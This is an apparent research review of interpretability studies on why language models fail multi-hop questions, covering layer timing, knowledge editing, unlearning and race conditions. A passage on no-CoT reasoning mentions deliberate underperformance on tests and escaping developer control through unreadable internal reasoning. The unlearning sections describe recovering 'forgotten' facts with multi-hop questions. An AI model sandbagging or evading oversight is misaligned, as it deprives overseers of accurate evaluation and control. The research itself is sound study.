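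These patterns suggest that back-patching helps in different ways at the two positions. Biran and colleagues attribute the successes at the subject to the model getting a better chance to complete the first hop, rather than getting a finished "Lennon" sooner. At the final token, the copied state gains access to facts that may be stored only in the lower layers. In the Llama models, back-patching repaired more failures at the final token than at the subject, which the researchers take as a hint that the main problem is at the final token. But the difference was under four percentage points in three of the four Llama models, and in both Pythia models back-patching repaired more failures at the subject.

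Back-patching makes it likely that some failures come from the order in which the layers run. The 66 percent figure is best read as an upper estimate of the share of failures in one model that some rerun of its layers can fix.

### When the answer seems to come before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether models take the hops in order. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and the intermediate answers listed for each. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. If a model took the hops in order, the first answer, Lennon, should become readable before the last, Tokyo.

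The researchers applied Patchscopes to questions that GPT-J or Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and for which the model also got every component fact right. The table below gives the average layers at which the first bridge entity and the final answer appeared in Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of questions in which the final answer appeared first, among those where Patchscopes found both.

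| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the final token | Answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On average, it does not occur in two-hop questions, which agrees with the order that Biran and colleagues found. In three-hop questions, the final answer appears after the first bridge entity but before the second. It appears before the first bridge entity only in four-hop questions. The evidence from GPT-J is weaker, because even in four-hop questions the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

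The 37 percent for two-hop questions is harder to interpret. If these readings are accurate, then in more than a third of such questions the model has some information about the answer before the bridge entity is readable. But Patchscopes is noisy in shallow layers. When an inserted state contains little information, the model may generate common names, such as countries and cities, which are also common answers. The earliest layer at which a name appears is especially sensitive to this noise, because a single chance match can make the measured layer too early.

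To reduce the noise, the researchers discarded the 90 percent of continuations that were least similar to the question. The inversion in four-hop questions remained, but the gap narrowed from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they ranked all continuations together, and to 0.8 when they ranked them separately for each question. Ranking them separately also moved the final answer in three-hop questions from layer 4.6 to 7.4, well after the first bridge entity. Similarity to the question is an indirect test, since a plausible guess can also resemble the question. Counting how often the same states yield the answers to unrelated questions would be more informative.

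Liu and colleagues explain their results with two routes to the answer. The model can follow the hops, or it can recall the answer directly from the context, much as a person may have a hunch before working anything out. Let $w_{\text{hops}}$ and $w_{\text{direct}}$ be the probabilities that the model takes each route. Let $p_i$ be the chance that it gets hop $i$ right once it has the previous answer, and $q$ the chance that direct recall gives the right final answer. Leaving out less common routes, the probability of answering a question with $n$ hops correctly is roughly

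$$w_{\text{hops}}\; p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n \;+\; w_{\text{direct}}\; q$$

The first term shrinks with each hop because every step can fail. The second term doesn't multiply success rates across steps, so direct recall should matter more in long chains and in weaker models.

To test this, the researchers added noise to the subject and recorded the resulting activations. They inserted these one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disturbing shallow layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. Disturbing those layers did much less damage in Llama 3 8B. This limits what one can conclude from the inversion, because Llama 3 8B had the clearest early answers and its output depended less on those shallow layers.

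The same theory offers another explanation of the failures. When Llama 3 8B had learned every component fact, it correctly answered only 59 percent of two-hop questions and 41 percent of three-hop and four-hop questions. When it failed, later entities in the chain were less often readable in shallow layers, and the final answer often did not stand out in deep layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model recalled the answer too weakly or did not extract it. But we would also expect weak recall if the final token had read the subject too early, so these measurements do not rule out lateness as a cause.

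Back-patching does not show which theory is right either, because both imply that a more developed state would help in an early layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works by strengthening recall in the shallow layers, whereas Biran and colleagues suggest that it gives the model another chance to complete a hop.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of questions. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation. Liu and colleagues selected questions by whether the model correctly answered both the full question and its components. This method can leave in questions with guessable answers, and direct recall would be more common in a set that includes them.

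Direct and step-by-step routes can also coexist. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to an internal feature for Texas and then to Austin, while another went more directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the output. This is strong evidence that a deployed model can use a bridge entity, but because the model answered the original question correctly, the example cannot explain failures on other two-hop questions.

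### When the bridge entity competes with the answer

When a model fails a two-hop question, it often stops one hop short and answers with the bridge entity. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions in which all three entities were people, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. The model ranked the correct answer highest of three candidates in 52.3 percent of cases, the bridge entity (here Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4 percent, and the person who fits the second relation alone (Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3 percent.

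To find out where these answers come from, Yu and colleagues developed a method called logit flow. It scores each neuron by how much its contribution $v$ raises the log probability of the predicted word $s$ when added to the state $h$ that enters its layer:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Neurons in early layers rarely promote a word directly, so the method also measures how strongly they activate the important attention neurons in later layers. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows which parts of the computation lead to the answer.

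For a single fact, such as "Mozart's mother is", lower layers at the name gather the model's stored information about Mozart. This includes both parents, because the word "mother" comes later and isn't available at that position. Deeper layers at "mother" and at the final token then combine these features with the relation to select Maria. In Llama 2 7B, the general features of a person were mostly in layers 7 to 20, and the combinations with a relation in layers 20 to 31.

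In the two-hop question, the position of "mother" goes through the same computation, since it can't read the later word "spouse". Its upper layers therefore prepare "Maria" as if she were the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the final token relied more on these upper layers than when the model answered correctly, and it read them at about layer 28. By then, the layers that hold the features of Maria had already run, leaving only the last few to find her spouse. Those last layers raised the probability of "Leopold", but the information from "mother" raised the probability of "Maria" more.

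Yu and colleagues say that their results "partially align" with the account by Biran and colleagues. Lateness was only part of the problem, because the second fact was still partly accessible at layer 28. The model failed because the late signal strengthened the wrong name directly and the right name only through a weak further step.

Stopping the final token from reading "mother" in the top layers could show whether competition or timing is the main problem, because it wouldn't make any information arrive earlier. If competition is the main problem, this should correct some answers. If timing is, it would remove Maria but leave Leopold just as hard to find. Yu and colleagues instead trained an added module that feeds late states into an early layer, which changes both timing and competition at once.

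The result may also depend on the phrasing of the questions. In "Mozart's mother's spouse", the model reaches the first relation before the text indicates that a second will follow, whereas in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the subject. And when all three entities are people, the bridge entity is a plausible answer, which it would not be if the question asked for a city. Competition may therefore explain a smaller share of the failures that Biran and colleagues collected than of those in this experiment.

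### How well models now answer without written steps

All these experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most were much smaller. Larger and newer models answer more multi-hop questions in a single pass, but their success varies greatly with the facts involved. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80 percent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. A general shortage of layers would explain this gap only if representations of years form much later than those of countries, or if the upper layers store much less about years.

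Training experiments also give mixed results. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports 2024 experiments in which Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes failures to second hops outside the training distribution, which raises the question of where in the network a model stores each fact.

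Two-hop accuracy also depends on scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of different designs from scratch and tested them on birth years. Every model scored at least 99 percent on one-hop questions without background text, but most stayed near random guessing on two-hop questions. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

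By 2026, the strongest commercial models could answer questions with well over two hops. In September, Subramani gave 24 hand-written puzzles to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, and told them to answer immediately. He ran each puzzle at least 20 times per model and checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens. In one group of puzzles, the answer was the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport was named after the inventor, and each version of the puzzle identified that capital less directly than the one before.

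| How the puzzle identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| By its place on a named river | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river identified by a city on it | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with that city identified as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when one or more of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He describes the test as unsystematic, and Astra may have skipped some steps. Still, the last row shows that knowing each fact was not enough, as in the older and smaller models. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, but its accuracy fell from 62 to 20 percent when it needed that fact.

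Astra's advantage may come from the looped design that Kahn reported, though Raschka still refers to "architecture rumors". Subramani suggests that looping helps because a model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, and can carry much more information into each new attempt than a single written word would hold. This would work much like back-patching, except that the model would have learned during training to use the returning state. Looping remains a hypothesis for Astra's advantage because Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence.

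The improvement matters for safety because people who monitor a model's written reasoning can't see steps that it completes internally. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this ability on 43 sets of tasks, most of which were not multi-hop questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. This task length had doubled roughly every year since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. Subramani reports early indications of around 30 minutes for Astra, although it still failed puzzles that he thinks would take an informed person less than two minutes.

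Subramani guesses that a model would need at most about three hops to deliberately underperform on a test, but many more to escape its developer's control. If late-forming bridge entities are part of what limits the number of hops a model can make, a design that fixes the problem will also let models do more reasoning that nobody can read.

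## Facts stored in layers that a second step cannot use

A bridge entity that forms late is still useful if the layers above it can supply the next fact. Researchers struggle to establish how often this is true in pretrained models, because they did not choose the training data and cannot easily tell which layers hold which facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so that they could control which facts appeared in combination during training.

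### Transformers trained on invented facts

The researchers generated 2,000 entities and linked each to 20 others through randomly chosen relations, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-hop fact joins two of these. The model saw all 40,000 single facts in training. It also saw many two-hop facts, but the researchers built these from only 95 percent of the single facts, so the other 5 percent appeared in training only on their own.

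The main model had eight layers and fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it got at most 9.2 percent of new combinations right, even when both facts had appeared in other combinations. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on combinations of such facts was almost perfect. This long delay between fitting the training data and generalising from it is called grokking. On combinations of facts it had only seen singly, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

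With the logit lens and activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the trained model answers in two stages. The lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the bridge entity is present at the position of the first relation. The second relation stays at its own position until then. Layers 6 to 8 combine the two and look up the second fact. The lower layers have already run by that point, so the upper layers need a second copy of every fact they supply.

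Training creates this second copy because it requires fewer stored entries than memorising every combination. Let $N$ be the number of single facts that appear in combinations, and $\varphi$ the number of two-hop training examples per such fact. Memorising everything takes $(1+\varphi)N$ entries, or $8.2N$ with the $\varphi$ of 7.2 used here, while two copies of the single facts take at most $2N$. As expected from this explanation, a larger $\varphi$ made the model generalise sooner, while a larger dataset with the same $\varphi$ made no difference.

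However, a second copy of a fact does not help the model in training if that fact never serves as a second step. This was the case for the 5 percent of facts that appeared in training only on their own. When a question needed one of them as its second step, the model had learned both facts and completed the first step, with the bridge entity still forming at layer 5. Layer 5 was too late only because the second fact was stored in the layers below it and not in the layers above.

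The same kind of model also learned a second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age. It succeeded even with facts it had only seen on their own, which shows that combining two facts is not in itself the problem. The model can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

### What happened when layers shared their weights

The researchers then made the last four layers share weights with the first four, so anything stored in the lower half was also stored in the upper half. This model did learn to combine facts it had only seen separately, though much more slowly than it learned the other combinations.

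This is better evidence than layer measurements in a trained model, where late formation and failure may both come from a third cause, such as an obscure subject. It also avoids the ambiguity of back-patching, because a token still passes through each of the eight layers only once. Sharing changes which facts the upper layers can supply, and the failure goes away as the account predicts. But sharing also halves the number of separate weights in the layers, which may itself push a model towards more compact solutions. An unshared model with equally few weights would be a useful control.

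Unlike these small models, pretrained models are trained on well-known facts in many contexts, so they may have copies of many of these facts in their upper layers. Which facts have such copies would depend on the training text. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, which also trained transformers from scratch, found that generalising to new second hops depends on having seen particular kinds of combination in training. The same dependence on training text could explain why Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two newly taught facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* treats weight sharing as a known way around the problem, but questions whether the long training that grokking requires is worth the computation.

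### One edited fact, two routes

Knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a few chosen weights without retraining the model, offers a test in pretrained models. Many methods edit the MLPs in early layers so that, for example, the internal representation of "Spain" retrieves "Hartford" as its capital instead of "Madrid". An edited model usually gives the new fact when asked for it directly, but often reverts to the old one when the fact is only one of several steps needed to answer a question.

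Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, explained this by layer depth. Suppose that an edit in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, changes Spain's capital to Hartford. In the prompt "The capital city of Spain is", the edited layers add the new capital at the position of the word "Spain". They do the same in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", so Hartford is available by about layer 8, leaving 20 layers to find its mayor.

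The prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" does not mention Spain, so the model has to infer it. On questions of this form, the logit lens showed the inferred entity most strongly at the final token in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. The edited layers have already run by the time the model infers "Spain". If the MLPs in later layers also associate Spain with Madrid, the model will answer "Madrid".

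To test this, the researchers edited facts in layers 3 to 8 with an existing method, PMET. They then asked about 300 two-hop questions that used the edited fact in the first step and about 300 that used it in the second. The model gave the new answer 64.3 percent of the time for the first type and 2.9 percent for the second. Before editing, the two types were much closer in difficulty, and the model gave the original answers 50.6 and 41.7 percent of the time.

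### Editing deeper layers as well

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, adds a second edit in layers 16 to 20, at the final token of a two-hop prompt such as the one about Barcelona. The table shows results for GPT-J on a set of multi-hop questions, including results for versions of IFMET that lack one component. An edit succeeds on a direct question if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

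| Edits made | Multi-hop questions correct | Direct questions successful |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, direct prompt (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| The same, then deeper layers with two-hop prompts (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| The same, then early layers again with two-hop prompts | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| The same, then deeper layers with direct prompts | 17.7% | 100% |
| Deeper layers only, with two-hop prompts | 23.1% | 66.6% |

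IFMET uses practice questions much like those in the test, which could raise its score regardless of which layers it edits. In the third row, however, the same practice applied to early layers did not help. The fourth row shows that editing deeper layers isn't enough by itself either. An edit takes effect only when the model's internal state resembles the one for which the researchers computed it, and "Spain" as a word in the prompt may produce a different state from "Spain" as a conclusion the model reaches. Results for Llama 2 7B followed the same pattern.

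On a larger set of MQuAKE questions, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5 to 33.4 percent when the edited facts came at the end of the chain. When they came only in the middle, accuracy went from 16.1 to 15.3 percent. The depth account predicts an improvement there too, since a middle fact is also never a first step. The extra edits also reduced the share of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged, from 78.6 to 69.9 percent in the GPT-J experiment.

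If depth matters, an edit made only in late layers should have the opposite weakness. For "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the early layers would still supply Madrid, and the edited capital would arrive after the model had begun to look up Madrid's mayor. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared ROME, which edits an early layer, with WISE, which adds new weights to a late one. In Llama 3 8B, ROME's accuracy was 16.7 percent when the edited fact came first and 7.8 percent when it came second. WISE scored 49.9 percent and 67.4 percent, respectively. The directions were the same in Qwen2.5 7B, although ROME's two scores differed by only about 2 points. These opposite patterns are hard to explain if second steps are simply more difficult. But WISE still succeeded in about half of the Llama cases where the edited fact came first, so the order of layers is not a strict barrier.

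### Other reasons why edits fail

Yao and colleagues also tested IFMET, in their own implementation, and Llama 3 8B answered only 23.2 percent of multi-hop questions correctly. Fine-tuning on plain statements of the new facts reached 27.6 percent, and their own method, CaKE, reached 57.3 percent. CaKE trains small added weights in all layers, using short exercises that require the new fact at different stages. To teach that a person is a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another gives the page on which a book discusses each country and asks for the page about this person's country. Practising the use of a fact therefore seems to be more effective than putting it at two depths, as IFMET does, perhaps because practice also teaches the model to pass the result on.

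Unedited models have similar trouble. Yao and colleagues studied two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B failed although it knew both facts. In one group of failures, the model could use the same bridge entity and second relation correctly in other questions. The bridge entity reached the final token at layer 9.8 on average in these failures, compared with 13.2 for correct answers, and the researchers suggest that its signal was too weak. In another group, the model never managed the second step from the bridge entity. They found the entity at the final token in only 17.7 percent of these cases, at layer 21.1 on average. An edited fact could fail for either reason, or because a competing association overrides it, as when a model asked for the country of Hamlet's creator answers "Denmark".

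The old answer may also survive because the model never used the edited fact. If it associates Barcelona directly with Madrid, changing Spain's capital might not affect the answer, whichever layer is edited. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. To see how common direct recall is, Yao and colleagues edited the first fact in questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even without the first relation. The answer changed accordingly in about 65 percent of cases, so the model had been using the fact in those cases. Direct recall remains a possible explanation for the other 35 percent.

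### Facts that survive unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge, such as private data or dangerous technical information, from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. The editing results imply that removing a fact at one depth may not remove it at other depths where the model uses it. A model could then pass a test of direct questions about the fact and still use it as a step towards another answer.

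In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then tested it on questions that depend on those facts, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. With one common unlearning method, combined with training to retain other facts, the share of targeted facts that they could still extract fell from 99.2 to 66.8 percent. For multi-hop questions that depend on those facts, the share fell only from 98.1 to 90.0 percent. Making the model forget more facts lowered the second figure further, but it also damaged the model's answers to multi-hop questions that it was supposed to retain.

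These averages combine questions in which the forgotten fact comes at different points in the chain. In the Tesla example it comes first, so early layers should look it up as they do for the direct question, and depth would not explain why the fact survives. Splitting the questions by the fact's position, as Zhang and colleagues did for edits, would test the depth explanation more directly.

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, also recovered supposedly forgotten information with multi-hop questions. According to *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, a summary of that work, direct questions usually follow the main pathways that unlearning disrupts, while multi-hop questions use other routes that often remain intact. But a question that uses another name for the subject can also recover a fact, without a second hop. Another explanation, from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, is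 that the model may still be able to infer the fact from related facts.

Multi-hop questions sometimes reveal less surviving knowledge than direct ones. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost. The loss was smaller on multi-hop questions than on direct ones in 10 of the 18 combinations, as the depth account would suggest, and larger in the other eight. A model can fail a multi-hop question at more steps, so general damage to the model may hide a surviving fact. The method also mattered, since two left more knowledge accessible through multi-hop questions than through direct ones in all three models, while a third left less in all three.

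A more direct approach is to look for the fact layer by layer. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared three versions of a model: one trained on everything, one that never saw the facts to be forgotten, and one that had unlearned them. They copied hidden states at layer $l$ from the second version into the first and measured the drop $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$ in the log probability of the right answer. A clear drop means that the full model's state at that layer normally carries the fact. Repeating this with the unlearned version gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. The score for one fact is

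$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{never}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}}$$

where the sums cover only layers with a drop above 0.05, and "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's states carry no more of the fact than those of a model that never saw it, and 0 means that the fact is intact.

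In tests on small Llama models, this score separated models trained with and without the facts better than 19 other measures did. It also detected remaining knowledge that purely observational measures missed, and showed that the same unlearning method can erase a fact to different depths for different types of prompt. But the score measures how much knowledge of a fact remains when the model has to state it, not whether the model can use the fact as a second step.

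*TULIP* (2026) warns that when the model being patched already knows the fact, its later layers may complete the fact themselves. Lee and colleagues' baseline partly addresses this by excluding layers where the full model recovers the fact without help, but the full model might still amplify a trace too weak for the unlearned model to use. *TULIP* instead patches into a model that never learned the fact, and finds that the layer by which a fact has formed varies widely across inputs. An unlearning method that always edits the same layers may therefore miss some of the facts it is meant to remove.

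## Context that is read before it has settled a word's meaning

When a model fails a two-hop question or fails to use an edited fact, the layers that hold the fact it needs may already have run. Information can also form too late when the model needs no further fact. If someone is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, the bank is probably the edge of a river. A language model can work this out at the position of "bank" by combining the word with the earlier mention of fishing. Suppose the next sentence is a question about whether the bank is a financial institution. The positions in the question need the interpretation formed at "bank", but they may read from that position in layers where its state still fits both meanings.

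In *Racing Thoughts* (2024), Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun proposed this explanation for answers that ignore context. They cite a September 2024 conversation in which Google's Gemini took a bank to be a river bank and, one message later, took the same bank to be a financial institution.

### Two processes that run in parallel

A race condition is a fault in which a system that runs several tasks in parallel gets the right result only if they finish in a certain order. For example, a booking system has a race condition if it can offer a seat to a second customer before it records the sale to the first.

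In each layer of a transformer, "bank" takes in information from the words before it while a question later in the text takes in information from "bank", so the question can take in that information before the word's meaning is settled. Each layer's update to the question can use only the representation of "bank" from the layer below, even if the model has already worked out in a higher layer that the word means a river bank.

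The race conditions hypothesis consists of two claims. The first is that information about the ambiguous word reaches the question only in a limited range of layers, so anything the model works out about the word later does not affect the answer. The second is that wrong answers occur because the model is still working out the word's meaning in those layers. The first claim could be true even if the wrong answers had other causes, so each claim needs its own evidence.

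### Adding irrelevant sentences

Lepori and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B, an open 42-layer model from Google, and repeated them on Llama 2 13B. They wrote three sets of yes/no questions that a model can answer only by using a cue in the prompt. The first set has 20 ambiguous words, with a cue for each of two meanings. In the second, the prompt states that a country has renamed its capital, for instance that Cairo is now called Beirut, and the question asks about the capital's name. In the third, the prompt implies the gender of someone in a profession. For example, it describes a soldier as somebody's grandmother, and the question asks whether the soldier is a woman.

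To make the task harder, the researchers added up to five random Wikipedia sentences before or after the cue. The prompts were still short, at most about 200 tokens.

Each prompt came with two questions, such as whether the bank is a geographical feature and whether it is a financial institution. The model had to answer both correctly to score. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25 percent.

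Gemma almost always answered correctly without distractors, but its accuracy fell sharply on all three sets as the number of distractors grew. Distance between the cue and the question can't fully explain this drop, because Gemma often did better when the cue came before all the distractors, where it was farthest from the question.

For the measurements inside the model, the researchers chose the number of distractors and the cue position that brought accuracy closest to 50 percent, so that an intervention could either raise or lower it. Starting accuracy was 50 percent for ambiguous words and 49 percent for capitals, but 85 percent for professions, where an intervention could add at most 15 percentage points.

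### When the question stops using context

To look for a reading window, the researchers first measured how much attention later positions pay to the key word, such as "bank", in each layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{AttentionMass}_l = \sum_{n=s+1}^{N} \sum_{h} A_{n,s,l,h}$$

Here $s$ is the position of the word, $N$ is the last position in the prompt, and $A_{n,s,l,h}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives to position $s$ when it updates position $n$. On all three sets, the total was highest in the middle layers. However, a high attention weight does not show that the information a head copies affects the answer.

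They then applied the logit lens to the last position to find out when the model settles on an answer. Let $z_l$ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" after layer $l$. The researchers compared its average for questions that the model went on to answer correctly with its average for those it got wrong:

$$D_l = \overline{z_l}^{\,\text{right}} - \overline{z_l}^{\,\text{wrong}}$$

They calculated this separately for questions where the correct answer was "yes" and where it was "no", then took the difference to remove any general tendency of a layer to favour "yes". The difference stayed near zero through the early layers and became clear around layer 20, about halfway through the model. The decision may have formed somewhat earlier, because the logit lens can detect information late.

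Attention ablations, which blocked attention to the cue or to the distractors in five layers at a time, gave causal evidence. In roughly the first half of the layers, blocking the cue lowered accuracy and blocking the distractors raised it. In later layers, neither affected the answer.

This shows when context stops mattering, but it doesn't isolate the step from "bank" to the question, because the question could also read "fishing rod" directly. Blocking only the question's access to "bank", one group of layers at a time, would locate the window more precisely.

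Other research suggests that such a window closes, though the depth varies. In the earlier layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the model hardly affected later positions. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the change about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the interventions that had an effect shifted from those on the input context to those on the predicted output.

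### How distractors affect the word's meaning

The second claim requires evidence about the word itself. Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes to see how the model interprets an ambiguous word as it moves through the layers. They took the word's hidden state after every second layer and inserted it into a prompt for the model to describe something. They then used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge which meaning the description matched. They counted a question pair as correctly interpreted by layer $m$ if the state from at least one layer up to $m$ gave the right meaning.

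With distractors in the prompt, the right meaning tended to appear in later layers. The measure counts a meaning as present from the first layer with a correct description, so one lucky description can make the meaning seem to form too early. It also can't show whether the meaning later disappears. But prompts with and without distractors were measured in the same way, so these flaws are unlikely to explain the delay.

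The comparison between right and wrong answers fits the hypothesis less well. When the model answered incorrectly, it had interpreted a smaller share of words correctly overall, and some words didn't get the right meaning in any layer. Lateness can't explain those failures, because the correct interpretation never formed.

A word's meaning plausibly takes many layers to settle. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers use little context and mostly guess common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the text. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of the same word in sentences that give it different meanings. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, the two states differed most in the middle layers and became more similar again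 towards the end. In the Qwen model, the median cosine distance between them (zero for vectors that point in the same direction) was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late ones.

Despite the late convergence, the model had not lost the meaning. When Scott and colleagues swapped late states between the two sentences, about 95 percent of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. The study used no distractors, though, and did not test whether later words read the ambiguous word too early. Some of its sentences also give the clue too late for a model that reads left to right. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" cannot reflect the river, so part of the measured difference must come from something other than the intended meaning.

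### Giving the question a better version of the word

If an unfinished interpretation causes the wrong answers, replacing it with a better one should correct them. Lepori and colleagues tried this in several ways, always changing only the state at the key word.

In cross-patching, they ran the prompt without distractors, recorded the state at "bank", and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the prompt with distractors. They tried every second layer in the lower half of the model, about 11 in total, and counted a pair as repaired if patching at any one of them made the model answer both questions correctly. Accuracy rose on all three sets, so at least some of the errors depended on the state of this one word. But the better state came from an easier prompt, so the test doesn't show that the model would have reached it with the distractors present.

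Back-patching can show this because the copied state comes from the same prompt. The researchers copied states from the upper half of the model into the lower half, using about 120 combinations of layers, and this also raised accuracy on all three sets. The result suggests the model often had a usable interpretation of the word in its upper layers even when it gave the wrong answer.

However, the copied state also gets extra processing, as it does with two-hop questions. If a researcher copies the state of "bank" from layer 30 to layer 8, it passes through layers 9 to 30 a second time, where it can pick up information from "fishing rod" again and develop further. Lepori and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the late state was unfinished and became correct only through this extra processing.

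They therefore added a version called frozen back-patching, which inserts the same state after every layer from the target to the source, here from layer 8 to layer 30. This overwrites whatever layers 9 to 30 would add to the state at "bank". The word gets no further processing in these layers, but the tokens of the question can use its late interpretation in all of them. Freezing the state should remove the earlier gains if they came from extra processing, but preserve them if the interpretation only had to be available sooner.

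The gains were similar to those from ordinary back-patching. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the order of the two processes matters, rather than the extra computation. This is more direct evidence for late formation than the original back-patching experiments provide. It also supports a different kind of lateness from the one proposed for two-hop questions, where the model may need to pass a copied state through the lower layers to retrieve another fact. If that state were frozen, the model could not retrieve the fact at that position, so testing frozen back-patching on two-hop questions could help separate the two explanations.

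Extra processing still seems to contribute, because frozen back-patching worked less well than the ordinary version when the copying started at layer 2 or 4. A state from the upper half may need some adjustment before attention heads in such low layers can use it.

### How much could be chance

Trying many layers for each question pair makes an accidental success more likely. To control for this, the researchers added random noise to the word's state. They tried ten samples at each of two noise levels at every second layer in the lower half, for over 200 attempts per pair. The noise raised accuracy only slightly, far less than any other intervention, despite the larger number of attempts.

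But the noise was very weak. At the stronger level, its standard deviation was 5 percent of each component of the hidden state $h$. For noise $\epsilon$ of this size,

$$\frac{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \approx 0.05, \qquad \cos(h,\, h+\epsilon) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.05^2}} \approx 0.999$$

so the new state points in almost exactly the same direction as the old one. Replacing a state with one from many layers later can change it much more. The control therefore rules out that many tiny changes would have worked as well, but not that many large, meaningless ones would.

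This matters especially for yes/no questions. If a large disturbance made the model guess, each attempt would have a 25 percent chance of getting both answers right. The chance of at least one success would be 96 percent with 11 independent attempts, and nearly 100 percent with 120. Real attempts are not independent, and a disturbed model may give the same wrong answer every time. Still, a good control would insert states with irrelevant content that differ from the original as much as the copied ones do.

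*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a control closer to this, on mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 8B. It took about 65,000 patches that had led to a correct answer and replaced each inserted state with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still correct in 20.7 percent of cases, so most of the successes depended on the content of the state. That percentage could differ for the questions about ambiguous words.

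The search over layers also makes the method look more effective than it would be in use. Lepori and colleagues gained more than 30 percentage points only by choosing the layers separately for each question pair, and no single combination did as well. Choosing layers this way requires knowing the correct answers. The method also requires knowing in advance which word the model has misunderstood, which is easy in a test about the word "bank" but not in an ordinary conversation.

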